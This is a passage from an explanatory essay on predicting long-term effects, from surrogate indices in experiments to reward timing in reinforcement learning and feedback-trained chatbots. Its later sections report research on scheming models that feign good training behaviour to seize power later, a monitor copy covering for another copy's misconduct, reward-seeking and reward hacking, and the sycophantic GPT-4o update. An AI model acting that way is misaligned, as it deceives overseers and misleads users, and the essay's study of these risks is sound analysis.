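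Drift breaks comparability. The lender has to apply a link from loans made in 2020 or earlier to borrowers of 2027. Not every change in that link does harm. If both default rates have risen by ten points, to 60% and 20%, the index predicts the wrong default rate for each group, but the difference between the groups is still two points. If only the rate among borrowers who missed a payment has risen, from 50% to 70%, the true difference is three points. In general, if Δ(s) is the change in the average outcome for people with surrogate value s, the true effect differs from the estimate by

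$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(S(1))-\Delta(S(0))\big].$$

The error is therefore small when the treatment barely moves the surrogates.

### A nine-year test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside County, 4,405 people had access to the programme and 1,040 did not. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later outcomes and built the index using data from 13,725 people in three other counties. The table compares the index's estimates with the average effect observed up to each date, in percentage points.

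| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The programme's benefits faded, so the early effect was a bad guide to the nine-year average. The index allowed for the fading and was close to that average after six quarters, partly because the average includes those six quarters. They contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points, which left 4.4 points for the index to predict.

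In the first row, the index after one quarter gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7, far from the true effect. The interval is narrow because predictions vary less from person to person than real outcomes do, and it doesn't allow for the assumptions failing. Adding more early data helps with that problem. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) used the same programme to estimate how effects differ between people, and its errors fell as the early data grew from 2 quarters to 12.

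The trials in all four counties began in the late 1980s, so the index came from the same years as the outcomes it had to predict. An analyst working in the sixth quarter would not have had those records yet, and would have needed records of people who had looked for work about a decade earlier. The test is good evidence that the link carried over from one place to another, but it doesn't show that it would have held over time. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. Researchers would need to recheck those indices as the labour market changed.

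### How an index gets the sign wrong

Suppose an online service tests a change that raises the share of very active users from 40% to 50%. In the older records, 80% of very active users stayed for a year, compared with 50% of other users. The change also annoys people in a way their early activity doesn't reflect, which lowers everyone's chance of staying by five percentage points.

| | Very active users | Very active users who stay | Others who stay | All who stay |
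|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the change | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| With the change, according to the index | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| With the change, in fact | 50% | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The index predicts a gain of three points, but the true effect is a loss of two. A larger experiment would make the prediction more precise without correcting this error.

Athey and colleagues derive limits on how wrong the index can be when surrogacy fails. For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, with equally large treatment and control groups, their formula allows any true effect between −63 and +73 points. So even the direction of the effect depends on the surrogacy assumption. If the company has reason to believe that the effect through other routes is at most five points in either direction, the range narrows to −2 to +8 points.

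In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. This can happen even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service where subscribers with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Estimates from the older records therefore overstate how much extra viewing improves retention.

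This breaks Prentice's condition. Suppose two subscribers both watch ten hours a week, but only one has a new feature that encourages viewing. The subscriber with the feature probably has less free time, since the feature accounts for some of those hours, and is therefore more likely to cancel. Among people with the same viewing time, the feature still predicts cancellation, even though it affects cancellation only through viewing.

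A feature can raise average viewing but lower retention if it affects subscribers differently. Suppose half of the subscribers are loyal and will stay however much they watch. For the other half, each weekly hour of viewing adds five percentage points to the chance of staying. If a feature adds two hours a week for the loyal half and takes away half an hour for the rest, average viewing rises by 45 minutes, but retention falls by 2.5 points in the second group, or 1.25 points overall.

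Using more surrogates can reduce the error in predicting a long-term outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company runs informative adverts and learns that many people who click on them later buy the product. It then tests a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based only on clicks will predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website should make the index more accurate, because visitors who feel tricked tend to leave quickly.

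### What online platforms have found

Large online platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities discussed how well such tests predict long-term effects. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign. They also said that it is often hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, such as this week's visits for visits in six months. (For a chatbot, a user's rating of an answer is another early sign.)

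The best-known supporting evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked at 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation system from 200 experiments. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect on average daily activity over 63 days. About 95% of the launch decisions matched those based on the full 63 days of data.

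That figure makes the index look more useful than it is. Judged by two months of results, the index found only 65% of the versions that deserved a launch, and 79% of the versions it picked deserved one. Together, these numbers imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a company that never launched anything would have been right about 90% of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of the outcome was already known when the index was calculated.

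The index may still be worth using. No version chosen with it was significantly harmful at two months. Two-week tests would also let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that running 53% more would make up for the missed launches, as long as the extra ideas tested were as good as the old ones.

Sigerson and colleagues also collect results from experiments in which the effect changed a great deal:

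| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters from its ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
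| Pinterest added notification badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |

The first three effects changed sign, and all three involved the quality or relevance of what users saw. In the Facebook test of quality filters, a random group of users saw posts ranked without some of the usual filters, of which those against clickbait and pages full of adverts mattered most. After a month, they had seen about 0.4% more content than other users. A company that relied on that month's data would have concluded that the filters were bad for business. The workshop's participants said reversals are also more common in pricing and in games that push players so hard to spend money that they leave.

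Outcomes at two months are weak evidence about effects over years. Facebook's reversal came sometime between one month and two years, so a check on day 63 might have missed it. A 21-month experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of adverts. Its effects after a year could be more than twice as large as at two months. The experiment also tested methods that predict long-term effects from ordinary user records. Many of these methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, even when they adjusted for detailed user information.

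In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, the index's estimates of an effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on the actual revenue over 18 months. Together with the job-training study, this shows that an index can work over years, but each result concerns a particular kind of treatment. The Netflix tests were all of recommendation systems, and they provide little evidence about a loss of trust that builds up slowly.

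Nobody knows how common reversals are, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The workshop's participants thought reversals are overrepresented in publications, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. But long experiments are also a biased sample, since companies usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome because a company starts to target it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but may no longer predict activity on day 60. Records from before the company adopted the surrogate can't show this change.

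### Treatments that continue after the test

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the standard index estimates the later effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does. That suits a training course, but most companies need a slightly different estimate because they usually keep a new feature if the test goes well. The feature then keeps affecting users in ways that the early measurements can't include.

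Their method divides time into short periods. It estimates how users with and without the feature change from one period to the next, then applies those changes repeatedly to forecast later outcomes, much as some reinforcement-learning methods chain short observations together. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with over a million users, its bias was on average 60% smaller than that of two simpler forecasts. The method assumes that each period's measurements capture every effect of earlier exposure on the user. It also assumes that users keep changing in the same way after the test as during it, which may not hold if they slowly lose interest.

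### Allowing for hidden causes

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes by using proxies, which are indirect measurements of those causes. In a job-training study, the hidden cause might be ability, which affects both early employment and later earnings. The proxies could be a test score from before the training and a survey about job-search confidence after it. Each is a rough measure of ability, so adjusting for only one removes only part of ability's influence. With two proxies whose errors are unrelated, researchers can work out how much remains and correct for it.

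The proxies must meet strict conditions. Among people of the same ability and background, the test score must be unrelated to the training, early employment and the survey answers. The survey answers must not help predict later earnings once ability and early employment are known. The method still assumes that training affects earnings only through the surrogates. It relaxes the comparability assumption only slightly, because the link between early and late outcomes must still be the same in both datasets for people of equal ability. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, the method's estimates came close to the experimental result where the ordinary index was biased.

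Liu and colleagues propose a different safeguard for experiments in which at least some participants have already reached the final outcome. They calculate one estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and several that do, each with a different set of surrogates, then choose the one with the smallest estimated error, counting both bias and noise. If surrogacy fails badly, the procedure should choose the estimate that doesn't assume it. The lender can't use this method in 2027 because none of the borrowers in its experiment will have completed seven years.

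### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them instead of ordinary user records. Bibaut and colleagues compare how much each past experiment changed viewing with how much it changed retention. Because the experiments assigned users to groups at random, differences in free time can't create a systematic link between the two effects.

Chance differences between an experiment's groups can still create a misleading link between viewing and retention. If the treatment group happens to include more people with free time, both its viewing and its retention will look better. Most changes have tiny real effects, so these chance differences can outweigh them, and a simple comparison across experiments will again show the misleading link. Sigerson and colleagues note that it appears even in fake experiments made by reshuffling who was in which group. To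 remove it, Bibaut and colleagues split each experiment's users at random and measure the effect on viewing in one part and the effect on retention in the other. The chance differences in the two parts are unrelated, so they average out over many experiments.

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, extend this method to more flexible models and explain that it works if the surrogate and the hidden cause make separate contributions that add up to the outcome. This condition does not hold in the earlier example of loyal and less loyal subscribers, where an extra hour of viewing mattered to only one group. The method therefore corrects an exaggerated link but can still miss that kind of reversal.

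In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) drop the surrogacy assumption and treat each past experiment as a single example. They used 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the daily effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, they find past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path, then fit a regression that predicts the late effect from the early effects.

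Hartog and colleagues had good reason to avoid the usual assumptions with the DoorDash data. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the links were linear, the treatment effects should have followed the same trend as the outcomes, but a statistical test rejected this with a p-value of about 0.00002. They then trained their method on the earliest 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the next 50. It made smaller errors than two methods that first predict each group's average outcome and then subtract. They could not compare it with the surrogate index because the index needs records of individual users, and they had only group averages.

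The method replaces the surrogacy assumption with the assumption that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. A new kind of product change would break that assumption, and drift could too. A larger pool of past experiments offers closer matches, but it also includes older experiments, whose effects may have developed differently.

Past experiments can also show which surrogate leads to the best decisions, without a full model of why. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix compared possible launch rules on 123 past tests. As a result, it adopted a new combined measure, which it had calculated for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

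Companies whose outcomes arrive within two months can build such a pool fairly quickly, but a lender would need dozens of experiments that each ran for seven years.

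## Which consequences can shape an agent during training

In the reminder experiment, people chose the treatment and measured the result. A program can also choose treatments and learn from the results. Suppose the lender's program decides each month whether to send a borrower a reminder, offer a lower payment or do nothing. Computer scientists call such a program an agent and call training it with rewards reinforcement learning.

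At each step t, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state S_t. It takes an action A_t and then gets a reward R_{t+1}, a number such as the money collected that month. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Because an action can pay off later, training aims to raise the return, which adds up the rewards that follow:

$$G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots$$

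The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A simple training rule called REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t).$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the log of that probability fastest. Suppose an agent with a single parameter is equally likely to send a reminder or offer a lower payment, and α is 0.1. If it sends a reminder and the return is 2, the probability of a reminder rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the return is −2, the probability falls to 47.5%. Over many updates, actions with higher returns become more common.

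### Rewards that arrive too late

An update can use only rewards that have already arrived. Suppose the lender makes its last update on 1 July, and a borrower who got a lower payment in June defaults in November. The money lost in the default doesn't enter any gradient, so every parameter of the trained agent would be the same if the borrower had repaid, as in the earlier argument about two worlds with the same past.

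Discounting can make a reward nearly irrelevant even when it arrives in time. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066, so it must be about 150 times as large as an immediate reward to count as much. How long 500 steps last depends on how often the agent acts. For a default seven years away, the weights are:

| The agent acts | Steps in seven years | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
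| Monthly | 84 | 0.43 |
| Weekly | 365 | 0.026 |
| Daily | 2,557 | 0.000000000007 |

A lender that switched from monthly to daily decisions without changing γ would train an agent that all but ignores defaults.

Developers can choose the discount factor γ. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a task of fixed length needs no discounting, although many developers still use it to favour short-term rewards. But a reward that comes after the last update cannot affect training, whatever the value of γ.

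### The six-month example

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the length of training limits which consequences can shape a model. An update can respond to a consequence only after it has happened. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action, so training can't have penalised the model for ignoring such consequences.

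A consequence can shape the agent at most six months after the action that caused it, and only if that action was on the first day of training. For an action on 1 June, the limit is one month. If the developer always calculates the reward ten minutes after an action and never revises it, the limit is ten minutes for every action, because nothing later can affect the gradients.

Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to take consequences into account. Developers usually use "episode" more loosely, for something like one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot, which Carlsmith calls the "intuitive episode". The two often match because developers tend to give the reward at the end of the game or conversation and then start afresh.

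Training can shape an agent through consequences that fall outside what looks like a single episode. A language model predicts one token at a time, but its internal calculations for one token also feed into its predictions of later ones, so training favours calculations that help with later predictions. Treating each token as a separate episode would underestimate how far ahead the consequences that shape the model extend.

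*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, a model that is rewarded for writing a program and then separately for finding mistakes in it has gone through two episodes, even if both are in one transcript. Several transcripts that contribute to one reward form a single episode.

### Giving up reward now for reward later

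Whether training reaches past the developer's episode depends on the algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their agent plays against its own previous move. Each move is an episode, with these rewards:

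| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point now and subtracts a full point on the next move. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so each update counted only the current reward. They wanted the agents to defect, because an agent that learns only from immediate reward should have no incentive to change its surroundings for later gain.

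With REINFORCE alone, the agents almost always learned to defect. While the policy stays the same, the agent's current move doesn't depend on its last one. The bonus for having cooperated last time therefore favours neither move now, and its effect cancels out over many updates.

Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had been cooperating tended to score higher at each comparison, so their parameters spread. This happened mainly with large populations and frequent comparisons. In another experiment, a second REINFORCE learner replaced the copying and adjusted the agents' parameters to raise their total reward over a set number of moves. This also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one move.

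A third method, Q-learning, estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Because the agent tends to repeat its last action, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The estimate for defecting can then be no higher than the estimate for cooperating. When the agent started with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and its first move followed cooperation, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those settings, it always learned to defect.

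Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The site usually ended up with only one type of user. This extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the recommender's influence on users while the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't show how strong that influence is on real sites, because the researchers built it into the simulation.

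The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without population-based training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. Context swapping did not reduce the shift on the simulated news site.

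None of these results is an exception to the six-month limit. Population-based training could favour cooperation only because the rewards for it had already arrived. But the results show that a developer can't identify the incentivized episode just by setting γ to 0 or calling each move an episode.

### Joining short records together

Carlsmith points out that a developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year can't easily train it on year-long episodes, because each round of rewards takes a year to arrive. Reinforcement learning can partly avoid this delay by joining short records into an estimate of a longer path that nobody has observed, much as banks multiply the rates at which balances move from one stage of delinquency to the next.

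Suppose one set of the lender's records follows borrowers for six months after an offer of lower payments (A). At the end, 70% are up to date and 30% are behind. These are the possible versions of an intermediate state, B. Another set follows different borrowers from that state for six more months, to see who defaults (C). It shows defaults by 5% of those who were up to date and 40% of those who were behind. If nobody defaults in the first six months, the estimated default rate a year after the offer is

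$$0.70\times5\%+0.30\times40\%=15.5\%.$$

A value function does this joining automatically. The value v(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. After the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, training adjusts its estimate of v(s) towards

$$y=r+\gamma v(s').$$

Suppose a default counts as a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. From the second set of records, the agent learns that being up to date has a value of −0.05 and being behind has a value of −0.40. When it then updates on the first set, it values the offer at −0.155. The later defaults have changed how the agent rates the offer, even though they happened to other borrowers.

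The calculation is correct only if B captures everything about the past that affects C. This condition, P(C | B, A) = P(C | B), is called the Markov property. Lower payments could easily violate it, because a borrower may be up to date only because the payments are temporarily small, and may default when they rise again. If 15% of such borrowers default instead of 5%, the true rate is 22.5%. The lender could add the offer to its description of B, but would then need records of what later happens to borrowers who had the offer. The surrogate index depends on a similar condition.

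Because the lender has loans of every age on its books, it could in principle estimate outcomes over seven years from only six months of records, by combining 14 six-month estimates from loans of successive ages. The result would be an inference about today's new borrowers, and it would fail if the outcomes at any age changed before those borrowers reached it. Carlsmith's limit still holds for the observed consequences of an action.

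### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Developers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one, so that the agent sees more varied situations. If the real task would continue, the stop is a form of censoring. An agent trained as if nothing followed makes the same kind of mistake as a company that counts every pending click as a negative. The correct target, according to Pardo and colleagues, is

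$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended}\\ r+\gamma v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

They tested this on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move cost a point, and training episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as the end always headed for the nearer goal. An agent trained with the correct target learned to head for the more valuable goal, even from squares too far away to reach it within one training episode.

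In a simulation of a one-legged robot, an agent that trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. This was possible because the robot's position and speed contain nearly everything that matters for its next hop, and the simulated physics never changes. Few business decisions share these features. The result also shows that behaviour can last far longer than the period over which rewards matter. With γ at 0.99, a fall a million steps away has practically no weight, but at every step, avoiding a fall in the near future increases the agent's discounted reward.

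Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed game. The agent then needs to know how much time is left, because the best action can depend on it. Pardo and colleagues give an example where an agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives 1 point at once and then takes away 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the penalties would come after the end. Likewise, when the simulated robot had to cover as much distance as possible in 300 steps and was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and its fall didn't affect the score.

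### What a trained model may pursue

The six-month limit applies to the causes of the updates and doesn't determine what the finished model will try to achieve. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model that wants coins in the next ten minutes may earn the same reward as one that wants as many coins as possible, ever. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead, yet some people still care about the distant future.

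Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model's goals might come to include consequences beyond the episode. Goals don't usually have a time limit. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still have the goal of solving the problem after the five minutes are up. The model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which don't correspond neatly to calendar time once it works in the real world. And a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses might later reflect on them and settle on a longer-term goal.

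There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Later consequences can't directly push the gradients towards such a goal, and training penalises the model whenever it gives up reward for the sake of the distant future. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it gets a low reward. Developers can also offer the model such trades, for example fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it to refuse them.

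This remedy works best before the model has situational awareness, which means knowing that it is in training and how training works. After that, a model with a long-term goal might turn down the later coins because taking them would lead the developers to change its goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. No experiment has measured how likely this is, but in 2023 his personal estimate was about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained with the standard methods of the time on varied, long tasks.

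Training might create a long-term goal because scheming earns more reward. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because gradient descent changes a model in small steps that each raise the reward slightly. Slightly extending a model's time horizon might not lead it to scheme, in which case the change would earn no extra reward. He compares the process to making tiny changes to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family until they are devoted to the far future. But he doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a very large network are unreliable.

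Carlsmith thinks longer episodes may raise the risk somewhat because they give a model more practice reasoning about the future. But a month-long episode puts no more direct pressure on the model to care about the year five trillion than a five-minute one.

### An objection to the definition

A commenter on Carlsmith's text objected to his claim that, "by definition", training doesn't directly push a model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. The commenter argued that the definition specifies which events cause the updates, but not what those updates teach the model to care about. Suppose developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity and rewarded it for any sign of caring about the next century. All the rewards would come within minutes, but they would push the model directly towards a long-term goal. The commenter suggested replacing "incentivized episode"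 with "incentivizing episode".

The objection is right about the wording, and Carlsmith concedes part of it. He accepts that a long-term goal might earn more reward within the episode, for instance because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for the task. He also considers a company that rewards actions its managers expect to raise long-term profit, a kind of reward the next section covers. In such cases, he says, it is more natural to describe training as pushing the model directly towards the longer-term goal. He still calls such goals "beyond-episode" because their later consequences haven't influenced the updates. The objection doesn't refute that narrower claim, but the claim gives little reassurance about which goals a model will have.

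### Seeking reward within the episode or beyond it

Since then, researchers have paid more attention to models that pursue reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why the reward a model earns can't determine which motives it develops. A model that wants reward, a schemer that wants power later and a model with a well-matched set of narrow habits may all choose the same actions throughout training. Which of them emerges depends on other things, such as which motive is simpler, which needs less reasoning and what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes scheming more likely. But a schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training may remove that extra step if it never makes a difference.

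A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research considers a model that monitors another copy of itself for misconduct. If the monitor cares only about reward in its own episode, it has little reason to protect the other copy and will probably report what it sees. A model that cares about the reward of every copy might stay silent. If episodes affect each other in training, this silence could reduce the monitor's reward, so the updates would work against the wider goal. They would also favour a model that hides this goal until it can act on it safely. If training keeps every episode separate, the wider goal may not lower the model's reward and so may survive.

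Episode length also matters. A model that expects its reward after one short task has little time to seize control of anything. Redwood Research considers an attempt to seize control much more plausible if the model treats its whole deployment as one long episode.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training can make models more sensitive to what they think will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader, which assigns the rewards, preferred one coding style and that OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured how closely the copies' choices followed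 the grader's supposed preference. This effect tended to grow over the training run, while comparisons that left out the grader changed much less.

The same happened with honesty in a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in a late version of o3 than in an early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. In one coding comparison, the gap was 86 percentage points for this copy and 33 for the original model.

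These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. They don't show how far ahead the model looks, because a model that seeks approval for its own sake would give the same result as one that seeks it to protect a longer-term goal. A model's goals might also change after training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, acknowledges that the original left out the effect of a model's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives.

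### Learning across successive models

A consequence that arrives too late to train one model can still shape the next. If the lender's agent offers a lower payment in June and the borrower defaults in November, the lender can include that default in the training data for a new agent in January. Over a series of models, developers can respond to consequences that take longer to appear than any one training run lasts, if somebody records them and connects them to the actions that caused them.

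Choosing which models to keep can have a similar effect, like the copying step in population-based training. If a company repeatedly drops agents whose customers leave after two years, its later agents will tend to keep customers. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot matter much, so that only average performance over a long time counts. In such situations, developers can safely rely on later correction. A model may do badly when the world changes, but they can keep retraining it on new cases until it adapts, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm compared with everything at stake.

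In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, and k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on them. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what its developers intend, to at most about

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T},$$

leaving out constants. If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the limit means little unless ρk, the most damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

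Slow outcomes can make that damage large. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year and can lose up to $10,000 on each. If it waits seven years for complete outcomes before correcting its agent, it makes 7,000 loans in the meantime and risks up to $70 million. A large bank could survive that loss, but a small lender might fail before it can correct the agent.

Christiano's argument also has a gap when outcomes arrive late. He first assumes that developers can calculate how good each decision was, then acknowledges that in practice this may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He therefore settles for decisions that are best according to the best estimates available at the time. The mathematical guarantee covers only convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks don't have, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

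Even in a low-stakes setting, things can go badly wrong if people don't understand what the models are doing. Christiano imagines a world where big changes take thousands of small steps. No single step would be a disaster, but the situation could still get steadily worse.

Retraining doesn't protect against a mistake that can't be undone. If an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training process or take control of resources away from people, its developers may never be able to train a better successor.

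## Human feedback given before the consequences are known

Like Carlsmith's imagined company, developers train chat assistants with rewards that come before the results. People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a language model into ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it answers prompts, the training system scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

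People can't rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be chosen over it about 73% of the time. Training fits the scores to many such choices, made by people or by another language model standing in for them. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback is still central, although developers now also train on examples generated from written principles.

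A rater can check a sum immediately but has to predict whether advice will work out. Suppose a borrower asks a chatbot which of two loans to take and gives the answer five stars. That rating is a guess about how the loan will turn out, based largely on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot says the payments will stay affordable, the borrower will probably rate it higher, whether or not that is true. The incentivized episode ends with the rating, so training can reward the promise but can't respond to whether the borrower later keeps up with the payments. Missed payments can mislead a lender too, but the chatbot can raise its own rating just by sounding confident, and it can't improve the borrower's payment record that way.

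### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users, including one in which the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

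The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the data from the buttons probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

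Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

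The case is good evidence that a model can do well on ratings and user trials and still behave in a way that its developer rejects. It is weak evidence about late consequences, because anyone could see the flattery in the answers, and OpenAI recognised the problem within three days, before most of the advice could have had its full effect. OpenAI's accounts contain no figures on what happened to people who followed the advice. They also include no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. Confident financial advice that goes wrong after two years could have passed the same tests, and its wording might not have alerted anyone afterwards.

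### Ratings from users who have found out

Some users learn how an assistant's advice turned out before they rate it. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over a personal decision. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

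The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, but above average when users had come to believe something false. This pattern is consistent with ratings reflecting what the user knows at the time. However, the low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the flagging relied heavily on expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings are a problem for OpenAI's plan, since a user who never discovers the mistake may stay satisfied for years.

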